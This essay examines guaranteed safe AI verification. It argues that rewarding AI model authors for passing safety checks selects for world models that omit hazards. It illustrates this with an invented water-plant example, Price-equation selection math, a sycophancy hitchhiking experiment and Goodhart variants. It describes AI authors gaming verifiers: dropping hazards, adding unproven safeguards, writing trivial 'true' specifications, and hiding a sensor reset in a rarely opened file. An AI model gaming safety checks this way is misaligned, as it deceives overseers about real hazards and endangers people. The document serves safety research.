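# How rewarding AI model authors for passing safety checks can favor world models that leave hazards out

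## World models written by AI, and how their boundaries affect safety verdicts

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a program checks an AI system, or each of its outputs, before the output can affect the world. The program compares the system's behavior with a mathematical description of its surroundings and a stated limit on acceptable harm. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. The paper argues that developers of powerful AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and that testing alone cannot show that a system meets them, because testers see only a sample of the situations it will face.

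When a world model has to cover human users or a whole economy, writing it may be too much work for people, and AI systems may do much of it. A safety check cannot detect a hazard that the world model omits. If developers train or select AI authors based on whether their world models lead to a pass, world models that omit hazards could become more common, even if no author intends to deceive anyone.

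### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and its result, pass or fail, is the verdict. In the paper's self-driving car example, the specification is a ranked rulebook for driving, and the world model covers the other road users, the layout of the road, the weather and the time of day. The verifier may produce a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability that it does.

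An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols. A policy π is the rule the AI system uses to pick actions based on what it has observed so far. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a harmful outcome. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range.

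That expression does not include the real world, so the verdict holds only relative to the world model. If one world model is replaced with another while the policy and the specification stay the same, the verdict may change from fail to pass, even though the AI system will still do the same things to the same surroundings.

In AI research, "world model" more often means a neural network that has learned from data to predict what follows an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of such networks and distinguishes having enough information for a task from having enough for safety. This distinction also applies to models that people or AI systems write as code. Two situations may lead to the same reward but differ in the variable that determines whether an action is safe, and a network that learns only what helps it earn reward may leave that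 variable out. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that can be formally analyzed, with a measured error between the model and the environment. An error measured on past experience would presumably not reflect a hazard that had never occurred in it.

### What a world model has to cover

Definition 3.1 in the framework paper sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe system. The specification should encode society's criteria for risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should include all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, should conservatively over-approximate them.

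A sound over-approximation is a model that allows at least everything the real system can do. For a fixed policy, let *p*(*m*) be the highest probability of a violation under any behavior that the world model *m* allows. If a second model *m*′ allows everything that *m* allows and more, then *p*(*m*) ≤ *p*(*m*′), because the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. So if *m*′ allows everything the real system can do, the real probability of a violation is at most *p*(*m*′), and a proof that *p*(*m*′) is within the limit also shows that the real probability is.

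Hardly anyone expects a model of human behavior to be both readable and highly accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues instead recommend that the modeler define a class of possible behaviors for each person and that the verifier check the specification against every behavior in the class.

The same inequality also implies that removing behaviors from a model can lower *p*(*m*) or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Removing behaviors can therefore turn a fail into a pass, but never a pass into a fail.

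The verifier takes *m* as given and does not test the third criterion. Confidence in coverage has to come from elsewhere, and the paper's scale of world models, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, includes two possible sources. At Level 3, human experts fully audit the model, and at Level 4, it has been formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws. The criterion also defines relevance by reference to the specification. If the specification mentions only one harm, a model that omits every other harm can fully satisfy the criterion, and the only safeguard against this is the demand for collective deliberation.

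### Why AI would write the models

Engineers have written adequate world models by hand for environments they know or control, as with aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect handwritten models to give the best understanding of the assumptions involved, but they doubt such models will suffice for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They propose, among other options, that large language models write probabilistic programs, meaning code that describes a system, including its random elements. AI would do most of the labor, and people could still read the result. Dalrymple and colleagues place these models at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

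The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this through its Safeguarded AI program. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that the agency had dropped a funding round for specialized AI because he expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities by default. The current director, Nora Ammann, is, like Dalrymple, a co-author of the framework paper. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she described people and AI agents developing world models and specifications together, and listed water and wastewater operations among the possible applications. As AI takes over the search for proofs, she wrote, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people therefore need to audit most carefully. She left open how far people can rely on AI for this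 work, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the systems turn out to be. In an earlier post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann rejected fully automating world modeling because it would expose the result to an AI author's mistakes or misalignment.

AI already writes small world models as code. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) had language models write the rules of simulated settings, such as a triage queue, from plain-language descriptions. Their software accepts a program if it parses and runs in a sandbox without breaking conditions the user has declared. A second model may also criticize the program. The researchers state that acceptance certifies only that the program respects the declared conditions, not that its rules match the real domain. When a weak model with 3 billion parameters wrote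 the programs, the check accepted all of them, though none had every branch of the rules right.

### The model boundary and five ways to narrow it

A world model's boundary separates what the model represents from what it leaves out. A model author, whether a person or an AI system, can narrow this boundary in five ways. Suppose the system being examined is a controller that doses chlorine at a water plant.

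- The author can include fewer components or people. The model has a pump and a tank but no sensor that can fail, or no night operator.
- The author can choose a shorter time horizon. The model covers one day, while a sensor drifts out of calibration over months.
- The author can allow fewer inputs or starting states. Every run begins with a newly calibrated sensor and clear river water, never with the muddy water that follows a storm.
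- The author can allow fewer environment behaviors. The pump is in the model and can stop, but it cannot stick open.
- The author can count fewer effects. The specification limits chlorine in the outgoing water and ignores chlorine gas in the pump room.

Every world model leaves things out, because a model that omitted nothing would be as large as the world and no verifier could process it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be "complete", and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. Omissions do no harm as long as the remaining model is a sound over-approximation for the specification. The chlorine model can leave out the sensor's electronics, age and maintenance history and still cover drift, if it lets the reading differ from the true concentration by any amount up to a margin that the real sensor's error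 cannot exceed. It can leave out the color of the tank without any such allowance.

Short horizons can be legitimate in the same way. The framework paper suggests deploying an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. The model then only needs to cover that period. But daily clearance would still miss the drifting sensor if each day's model started with a newly calibrated one. Leaving starting states out of the model can therefore undo the protection that a short deployment was supposed to give.

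Computer security has real examples of boundaries that were too narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people have hacked formally verified systems by tampering with physical properties of the underlying hardware. A proof about software can be correct and still give no protection against such an attack.

A convenient boundary makes a pass more likely than it would be if the model included all the relevant effects. The term describes the boundary's effect on the verdict, not the author's motives.

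### An invented example: dosing chlorine

The following example about the water plant is invented, including all its numbers. Under the specification, the probability of exceeding the chlorine limit must be at most 0.10% a month. The author lists the possible causes and adds up their probabilities, which gives an upper bound on the chance that at least one of them occurs.

| What the world model includes | Probability of exceeding the limit in a month | Verdict |
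|---|---|---|
| Pump faults (0.02%) and control errors (0.03%) | 0.05% | Pass |
| Pump faults, control errors and sensor drift (0.20%) | 0.25% | Fail |
| Pump faults, control errors, sensor drift, and an operator assumed to catch 80% of drift events | 0.09% | Pass |

The controller and the plant are the same in all three rows. Pump faults and control errors alone total half the specification's limit. Sensor drift is a larger hazard than those two combined, and including it raises the total to two and a half times the limit. The operator then removes four-fifths of the drift events, leaving 0.04%, which brings the total back under the limit.

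The model with the operator has the widest boundary of the three, but its pass may still be unwarranted because it depends on the assumption that the operator catches 80% of drift events. If the operator catches a share *c* of these events, the plant passes when 0.05% + 0.20% × (1 − *c*) is at most 0.10%, which requires *c* to be at least 75%. If the operator catches only 70%, the total is 0.11% and the plant fails. An author with no records of the operator's performance might write 80% because it sounds reasonable, and that guess would decide the verdict. A wider boundary can therefore also help a model pass without good reason, if it brings in a safeguard that nobody has shown to work.

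A sound model of an operator whose skill is unknown lets the catch rate take any value from 0 to 100%. The verifier then has to consider the worst case, an operator who catches nothing, and the total returns to 0.25%. If good records showed that the rate was between 76% and 90%, the worst case would be 0.098%, and the plant would pass with evidence to support the result.

### Whether guarantees about models are guarantees about the world

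The best-known objection to the framework starts from the fact that its safety verdicts hold only relative to a world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that any proofs will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world and will not guarantee anything about the world itself. For example, engineers formally verified that the onboard software of the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof about the physical descent, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson added that a guarantee about physical events would require detailed data on initial conditions, which nobody can collect for most of the threats that matter.

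Ammann concedes in her reply that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect. But she uses a distinction from formal methods to argue that safety requires a sound model, not a complete one. A model is sound if all its claims are true, and complete if everything true can be deduced from it. A sound model can put a temperature below 50 degrees without specifying the exact value. For the same reason, the modeler often does not need full data on initial conditions.

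In her more ambitious example, which concerns viruses, predicting how often an infected person will cough would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests, it is enough to model whether any protein the virus codes for could let it in by pairing with a protein on the surface of human cells. The simulation need only cover a patch of membrane 100 nanometers in radius. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because over-approximation usually rules out some acceptable cases along with the dangerous ones.

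The reply seems right about precision. A crude model can support a true guarantee, and Dickson's point that models are simplified does not by itself defeat the framework. But whether a model is sound depends on where its boundary lies, because cautious estimates inside the boundary don't make up for a hazard left outside it. In the chlorine example, suppose the first model's cautious author raises pump faults from 0.02% to 0.04% and control errors from 0.03% to 0.05%. The plant still passes with a total of 0.09%, which is far below the 0.25% that includes drift, even though the author has been conservative about everything in the model.

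The virus test's verdict also depends on what its world model includes. Ammann offers the test to support the claim that a virus will not infect a human being, and it may well be sound for that purpose if the list of surface proteins is complete and viruses have no other way into cells. The framework paper's specification for DNA synthesis is wider, since it also bars sequences that could help someone produce toxic chemicals. A gene for a toxin can do harm without any virus entering a cell, so the protein-pair model omits hazards that this specification covers, however wide a range of interactions it allows for each pair. Hatfield-Dodds raises a related doubt about the state of biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, remarking that some 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown. A modeler can account for uncertainty about a quantity by giving it a wide range, but this doesn't account for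 a mechanism the modeler has not heard of.

Commenters beneath Ammann's reply ran into the same difficulty with the human mind. One asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, and rationing their use of the AI accordingly. The same commenter noted that this leaves out drugs and disease, which also act on the mind, and the extra information an AI system could leak through the time it takes to answer or the energy it uses.

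A modeler can try to cover such gaps with a general allowance. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview, Ammann said that a model of one domain should account for uncertainty at its boundaries, where it interacts with domains that nobody has modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version of this allowance. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the invented water plant, with one step an hour and 720 hours in a month, ε would have to be about 1.4 in a million to keep the risk from model error within 0.10%. Someone must also estimate ε, and an estimate based only on the hazards the author thought of will leave out the rest.

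A large allowance can make a model unusable. Ammann observed in the interview that she could easily draw up a model of toxicity that returned "uncertain" for every substance, and that nobody could then synthesize anything. One commenter on her reply, who had attended the workshop where the framework paper took shape, did not believe that sound over-approximations could be both achievable and informative. That may be too pessimistic for well-understood machinery, but in harder domains an author who wants a usable model, meaning one that passes at least some systems, has to decide which possibilities to exclude.

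Ammann relies on two further defenses, monitoring the system at run time and keeping the assumptions explicit. She argues that Dickson's objection applies to any safety method, because all of them rest on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that the framework at least puts those beliefs in writing, where outsiders can challenge them. This helps with assumptions that the author has written down. A reviewer of the chlorine model that includes the operator can ask where the 80% came from and request the records. But the model with only pump faults and control errors doesn't mention sensor drift, so a reviewer has to know about drift already to notice that it is missing.

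## The theory of selection on passing verdicts

A single world model that leaves out sensor drift is a mistake, but such omissions become systematic if models with them pass more often than fuller ones and somebody then keeps, copies or rewards whatever passed. Evolutionary biology has an equation for this process that applies to world models almost unchanged. In this section, a world model is narrow if it omits a relevant hazard and wide if it includes that hazard.

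### Where selection acts

Selection acts most directly in reinforcement learning. A model author writes several world models, a verifier checks each one, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trains language models this way to write mathematical proofs. A proof earns a reward of 1 if the proof checker Lean accepts it and 0 if not, with some further credit for individual steps. The method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These scores determine how training changes the model, and they don't depend on why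 an attempt passed.

Kim and Yun's models prove statements that someone else has fixed, so they cannot succeed by weakening the statement, as an AI that writes specifications or world models could. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains language models to write program specifications, explains that an annotation requiring nothing of the program, such as the postcondition "true", always verifies. Such an annotation can therefore receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails, and training may make models more likely to write it. The researchers guard against this by giving trivial annotations zero reward.

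Developers can get a similar effect with rejection sampling, in which they generate many world models, keep the ones that pass and fine-tune the author on those.

Selection also happens without any training. Suppose software repeatedly requests new world models from an author until one passes the safety check. The way the author writes models doesn't change, but the project receives only the model that passed, so the delivered models are a filtered sample of what the author writes.

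Finally, customers and developers choose between authors. A company that needs its water controllers certified this quarter will probably prefer the AI system whose models pass most often. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies a related case, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. Harris tentatively recommends basing that decision on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, because systems that deceive human judges would otherwise do better. An author that writes the world model partly writes the test it must pass, so a verdict is less objective than it looks.

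### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. The equation applies to any population in which some members leave more copies than others.

Suppose that world models of type *i* make up a share *x*ᵢ of the models the authors write. Let *f*ᵢ be the type's fitness, here the probability that a model of this type passes, and let *z*ᵢ be its value for some trait. If the trait is narrowness, *z*ᵢ is 1 for narrow models and 0 for wide ones. The mean trait value *Z* = Σ *x*ᵢ*z*ᵢ is then the share of narrow models, and the mean fitness *F* = Σ *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ is the overall pass rate.

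If only passing models survive, the share of type *i* after one round is

*x*ᵢ′ = *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ / *F*

so a type gains ground if it passes more often than average. The new mean of the trait is Σ *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ*z*ᵢ / *F*. Subtracting the old mean gives the change:

Δ*Z* = (Σ *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − *FZ*) / *F* = Cov(*f*, *z*) / *F*

The last step uses the definition of covariance, the mean of a product minus the product of the means. The share of narrow models therefore rises if they pass more often than wide ones, and falls if they pass less often.

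This version assumes a fixed trait, meaning that the next generation resembles the models it descends from. The full equation has a second term for differences between the two. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives both terms from the product rule for differences:

Δ*Z* = Σ Δ*x*ᵢ *z*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢ′ Δ*z*ᵢ

The sum on the left measures the effect of the change in shares, with the traits held constant. The sum on the right measures the effect of the change in traits, using the new shares, and is zero for a fixed trait.

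### A worked example

In an invented example, 20% of the world models are narrow at first. Narrow models pass 60% of the time and wide ones 15%, so 12 narrow and 12 wide models pass out of every 100. If developers fine-tune the author on those 24 and its next models have the same mix as the 24, half of them will be narrow.

The Price equation gives the same answer. The mean of the product of fitness and trait is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, and the product of the means is 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048, so the covariance is 0.072. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 0.24 gives 0.30, a rise of 30 percentage points from 20% to 50%. Each round multiplies the ratio of narrow to wide models by 60/15, or four, so the ratio goes from 1 to 4 at the start to 1 to 1, 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1.

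To calculate how strongly a pass indicates safety, suppose also that half of the designs are safe. Wide models pass 28% of the safe designs and 2% of the unsafe ones, which averages to the 15% above. Narrow models pass 60% of each group, because they omit the hazard that separates safe designs from unsafe ones.

| Rounds of selection | Narrow models | Pass rate | Share of passed designs that are safe | Unsafe designs passed, per 1,000 examined |
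|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24% | 72% | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 59% | 155 |
| 2 | 80% | 51% | 53% | 242 |
| 3 | 94% | 57% | 51% | 283 |

The designs are equally good in every row, but the pass rate more than doubles and the number of unsafe designs that pass quadruples. A developer who watched only the pass rate might conclude that the engineers had improved their controllers. A design that passes under a wide model has a 93% probability of being safe, compared with 50% under a narrow model, which is the same as before the check.

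The rising pass rate also follows from the equation. Harris shows that if the trait is fitness itself and nothing changes between generations, mean fitness rises by its variance divided by its mean. In the first round, the rise is 0.0324 / 0.24 = 0.135, which takes the pass rate from 24% to 37.5%. Because variance is never negative, this kind of selection cannot lower the pass rate, whatever trait causes the passes.

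The table describes repeated rejection sampling, in which each generation completely replaces the last. Retrying until a model passes is only the first step of that process. Half of the delivered models are narrow, but the author still writes narrow models only 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning usually changes the author in smaller steps. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives that the probability of an output changes in proportion to the learning rate, the output's current probability and a term that acts as fitness. The choice of training data adds random noise. A rare kind of output therefore gains probability slowly at first, and whether it becomes common may depend on chance.

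Suppose developers also intervene between rounds, replacing 30% of the accepted narrow models with handwritten wide ones before each fine-tuning. The second term of the equation is then negative. In the first round it is 0.50 × (−0.30) = −0.15, so the narrow share rises to 35% instead of 50%. After many rounds the share settles at 60%, where the replacements offset the advantage narrow models gain by passing four times as often.

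### Trait hitchhiking in language models

Real training does not simply copy whatever passed. It adjusts parameters that all of a model's outputs share, so rewarding one output can change the probability of others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a form of the Price equation that allows for this. Their population consists of all pairs of a prompt *x* and an output *a*, and each pair has a trait score *s*. The weight ω of a pair is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The mean trait score *T* then changes by

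Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

where E stands for the mean over the pairs before the step. There is no division by mean fitness because ω already averages 1. In the first round of the invented example, ω is 0.60/0.24 = 2.5 for narrow models and 0.15/0.24 = 0.625 for wide ones. If anyone can read the trait off the output, as with a hazard missing from a world model, then a given output keeps its score throughout training and the last term is zero.

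Researchers need the model from both before and after a training step to calculate ω, so Soubki and colleagues call the equation a method of accounting rather than a forecast. They define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward does not explicitly target but that becomes more or less common because training shifts probability toward or away from outputs that show it.

The researchers first tested the idea in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, then trained with GRPO for 2,000 updates. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. If no action had the trait, nothing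 changed. The sums from the Price equation necessarily matched the observed curves, because the equation holds by definition. The direction of the changes is more informative, since it shows that correlation with reward was enough to spread a trait that had no effect on reward.

Their experiment with a language model was about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. In five versions of the training, each prompt also contained a guess from the user, which had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% chance of being correct, depending on the version. A control version had no guess. They rewarded only correct answers, whether or not those answers agreed with the user. They ran each version three times, with 100 updates per run. Each update used eight answers to each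 of 16 new questions.

To measure sycophancy, they gave the models 512 further questions, asking each one twice with different wrong guesses from the user. They calculated how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when the user had suggested it than when the user had suggested the other one. The measure is 0 if guesses have no influence and 1 if the model always copies them. After training with guesses that were correct at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong guess. In the 10%, 25% and control versions, the measure ended near 0. The Price estimates came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

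The pattern makes sense given the reward for copying. With four options, copying a user's suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than choosing at random, but copying one that is right 75% of the time earns three-quarters of the possible reward without any arithmetic. The experiment never rewarded a wrong answer, but the models still learned to give wrong answers whenever a user suggested them.

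A further experiment with a larger model tracked 15 internal features during training on word problems. Features that at first correlated positively with correct answers generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones generally became less active. Most of this happened within the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving afterwards. If boundaries behave in the same way, an audit at the end of training would come too late to catch the change as it happened. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout the run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has a similar aim and introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how much different training pressures contribute to the spread of a trait.

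### Narrowing as a cause of the pass

Soubki and colleagues illustrate hitchhiking with the long-tailed widowbird, an African species whose males have tail feathers about half a meter long. They say long tails accompany other traits that make a male fit, but the tails themselves do not increase the number of his surviving descendants. This example is imperfect because, in the field study they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success. Their other example fits better. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats, neither of which made them tame.

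Narrowing a world model, by contrast, can cause the pass. In the invented water plant, deleting sensor drift from the model turns a fail into a pass even if nothing else changes.

The Price equation applies to both cases, because a covariance has the same value whether one variable causes the other or both have a common cause. Frank points out that such decompositions only describe change, and that interpreting them causally requires further assumptions.

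The difference affects which remedies work. A breeder who disliked floppy ears could breed from tame foxes with upright ears and keep selecting for tameness. If a developer started again with authors that write only wide models but kept rewarding passes, the first author to drop a hazard would have an advantage, and narrow models would spread again. Sycophancy in the arithmetic experiment is closer to this case than to the foxes' ears, because copying a usually correct guess is itself a way to earn reward.

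Some omissions may spread even though the verifier doesn't reward them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a related result about models that predict text. To reach the lowest possible loss, such a model only has to distinguish states of the world that make a difference to its training text. The simplest model that reaches this loss treats all other states as the same, and pressure toward simplicity tends to remove the distinctions that bring the least gain. The theorem concerns a network's internal representations, so it applies to written world models only by analogy. But if sensor drift never affects the verdict in any training case, an author who includes it does extra work for no gain.

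### Omitted hazards and exhausted verifiers

One of two reasons narrow models can pass more often is that they omit hazards that would break the specification. Omitting a hazard can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, and it causes harm when the design really is unsafe.

The other is the time and memory that verification takes. A verifier has limited amounts of both, and a wide model may exhaust them before the verifier reaches an answer. The design then fails even if it is safe. In Kim and Yun's proof training, Lean had a time limit of 15 seconds. If a model author's training counts running out of time as a failure, the author gets zero reward for a sound model that takes too long, just as it does for one that exposes a hazard.

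The size of this effect depends on how quickly the work of checking grows as a model gets larger. Many engineers describe systems in TLA+, a specification language, and check them with TLC, a program that visits every state the system can reach. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of reachable states grows combinatorially with the number of variables, so the computation needed for checking is a key consideration when designing models.

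*EPIC* (2026), a paper on network equipment that combines data from many computers, shows how steep the growth can be. In one mode, the model of an operation called Reduce has 1,394 lines and about 448,000 distinct states, and took nine seconds to check. The model of AllReduce is only 25% longer, but it has about 439 million distinct states and took 146 minutes to check, almost a thousand times as long. Even this model covers only a small tree-shaped network in which each client sends three packets and at most one packet gets lost.

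The water plant would have the same problem. Suppose its model has three pump states, 50 tank levels and four controller modes, or up to 600 combinations. Adding 21 possible sensor errors raises this to 12,600. If the author also records the sensor's age in days for a year, the total is about 4.6 million. A verifier that can handle a million states could finish checking the two smaller models but not the largest.

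Modelers usually respond by checking a small version of the system. *TLA-Verus* (2026) points out that this can miss errors that appear only as the system grows. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) notes that TLC's verdict is exact for the configuration it checks, with its particular constants, but does not establish that the system is correct in general. An author under pressure to save resources might therefore narrow the boundary by choosing smaller constants.

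More computing power would reduce the advantage narrow models get from being quicker to verify, but not the advantage they get from leaving hazards out. In the worked example, narrow models pass 60% of the safe designs and wide models only 28%. Suppose this whole gap comes from checks that run out of time, and a faster verifier lets wide models pass 60% of the safe designs and 4% of the unsafe ones. Wide models then pass 32% of the time overall. If narrow models again start at 20% of the total, they would make up 62% after three rounds instead of 94%. They would still spread because they still pass most of the unsafe designs.

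Pressure to simplify models is not always harmful, because it also rewards good abstraction. Cheng and colleagues' system, when modeling a hash map (a data structure that stores entries for quick lookup), represents the details that could cause an entry to be lost but leaves out the hash function, which none of the stated properties depends on. Replacing the chlorine sensor's 365 possible ages with a wide enough margin of error also makes the model smaller and keeps it sound. A reward for passing favors this model over the larger one, but it favors a model that leaves out sensor error at least as much.

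### When the pressure disappears or reverses

For two types of model, the covariance has a simple form. If a share *p* of the models are narrow, and narrow and wide models pass at rates *f*ₙ and *f*𝓌, then

Cov(*f*, *z*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*f*ₙ − *f*𝓌)

This is zero if all the models are of one type or both types pass equally often, and negative if wide models pass more often.

Selection can't spread narrow models if there are none. GRPO also makes no update when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, so designs that always pass or always fail create no selection pressure. But narrow models would be hard to exclude entirely, since Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems often write models that omit important behaviors. At the pass rates in the worked example, narrow models would grow from one in 1,000 to a majority in five rounds.

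The pressure also disappears once an author writes only narrow models, and by then correcting the reward may not help. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* warns that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards can collapse onto a few strategies. A better reward can't reinforce wide models that the author no longer writes, so developers have to supply them from another source.

Narrow and wide world models can pass at equal rates for several reasons. The author may not control the world model's boundary, as when a person writes the model and the AI system writes only the proof. The designs may have such large safety margins that they pass even with every hazard included. Developers may also penalize narrowness. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the unwanted trait's score from the reward. In the worked example, if reviewers rejected 75% of the narrow models that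 passed and none of the wide ones, the narrow models' success rate would fall from 60% to 15% and they would lose their advantage. If reviewers rejected more, the narrow share would shrink. But reviewers can only reject omissions they notice, so the advantage would remain for any kind of omission they miss, which is a Goodhart effect.

Wide models can pass more often if they add a safeguard. Suppose a regulator requires every model of the water plant to include sensor drift. A model without the operator then fails, while one in which the operator catches 80% of drift events passes, so selection favors the wider boundary. This is an improvement if the plant's records support the 80% figure, but a guess of 80% would also pass. Rewarding authors for passing verdicts therefore favors any safeguard they can get into the model, whether or not it works.

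Developers can reverse the pressure more reliably by rewarding something other than a pass. Cheng and colleagues look for bugs in existing software by having AI agents write TLA+ models of it. Their system compares each model with records of what the real code did. If the model does not allow a recorded behavior, the system repairs the model or corrects the recording. It then searches the model for violations and tries to reproduce each one in the code. It found and reproduced 249 bugs in 48 software systems. When success is measured by the bugs found, a model does worse if it leaves out the behavior that leads to a bug.

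The researchers still anticipate cheating, because an agent rewarded for matching the records could distort its model until everything matched. So they also use TLC to check that the model does not reach states it should not. The comparison with real code may miss rare failures, since the records contain only what happened during recording. It also requires a system that already exists and can run safely, whereas a new water controller needs a safety verdict before anyone connects it to the plant.

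## Goodhart effects and whether intent is needed

A pass rate can lose its connection with safety in several ways, and most of them do not require any intent from the author. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between a measure and its goal when somebody optimizes the measure. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to open problems in the theory of rational agents, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize. At the invented water plant, the measure is the world model's total risk, which decides the verdict, and the goal is to keep chlorine within the limit.

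### Four variants at the water plant

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between measure and goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. Suppose the plant's real risk is 0.12% a month, above the limit of 0.10%. Ten authors estimate it honestly and independently, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. Each author then has a 16% chance of producing a total low enough to pass. If the company commissions all ten models and submits the one with the lowest total, its chance of passing is 82%.

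A statistician who knew how widely the totals scatter could correct for this, and *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional variant as seemingly the easiest to beat. Omissions are harder to correct for, because nobody knows the size of a hazard that no model includes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimization depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal under a weak Goodhart's law and harmful under a strong one, and long tails make harm more likely. For world models, the gap is the risk that the model leaves out. It plausibly has a long tail, since most omissions, such as the color of the tank, matter little, while a few, such as sensor drift, outweigh everything in the model.

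Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary models of ordinary plants, a lower total usually indicates a safer plant. But pump faults and control errors alone contribute 0.05% at this plant, so no accurate model can give a lower total. If the regulator tightened the limit to 0.01% and the company kept the same equipment, only models that leave out a real hazard could pass. A stricter limit would therefore favor omission more strongly than a lax one.

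Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. A low total and a safe plant normally both result from equipment in good condition. Replacing a bad sensor improves both, while deleting the sensor from the model improves only the total. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies the effects of optimizing heavily for a learned reward, illustrates the same mechanism with answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. This variant fits boundary choice most closely because narrowing a boundary, like deleting the sensor, lowers the total without making the plant safer.

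Adversarial Goodhart differs in requiring someone who games the measure. At the water plant, the author would have to know that the verdict depends on drift and build the model to pass. For example, the author might include a drifting sensor but reset it at the start of each simulated day, in a file that reviewers seldom open. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models of 2022 as too weak for such strategies and predicted that later ones would manage them. A careless author could also write the daily reset by accident, so the file alone would not show whether the reset was deliberate.

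### What the proofs about proxy rewards establish

A proxy reward is one that training uses in place of the true goal. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that hardly any proxy meets this standard when the AI system can adopt any stochastic policy, meaning one that picks actions with certain probabilities. A proxy then meets it only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

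The proof relies on the linearity of expected reward, which is a sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Given two such sums with different weights, some small change in the policy will generally raise one and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues also show that leaving terms out of the true reward usually fails to produce a safe proxy. A safety specification that ignores chlorine gas in the pump room omits a term in this way.

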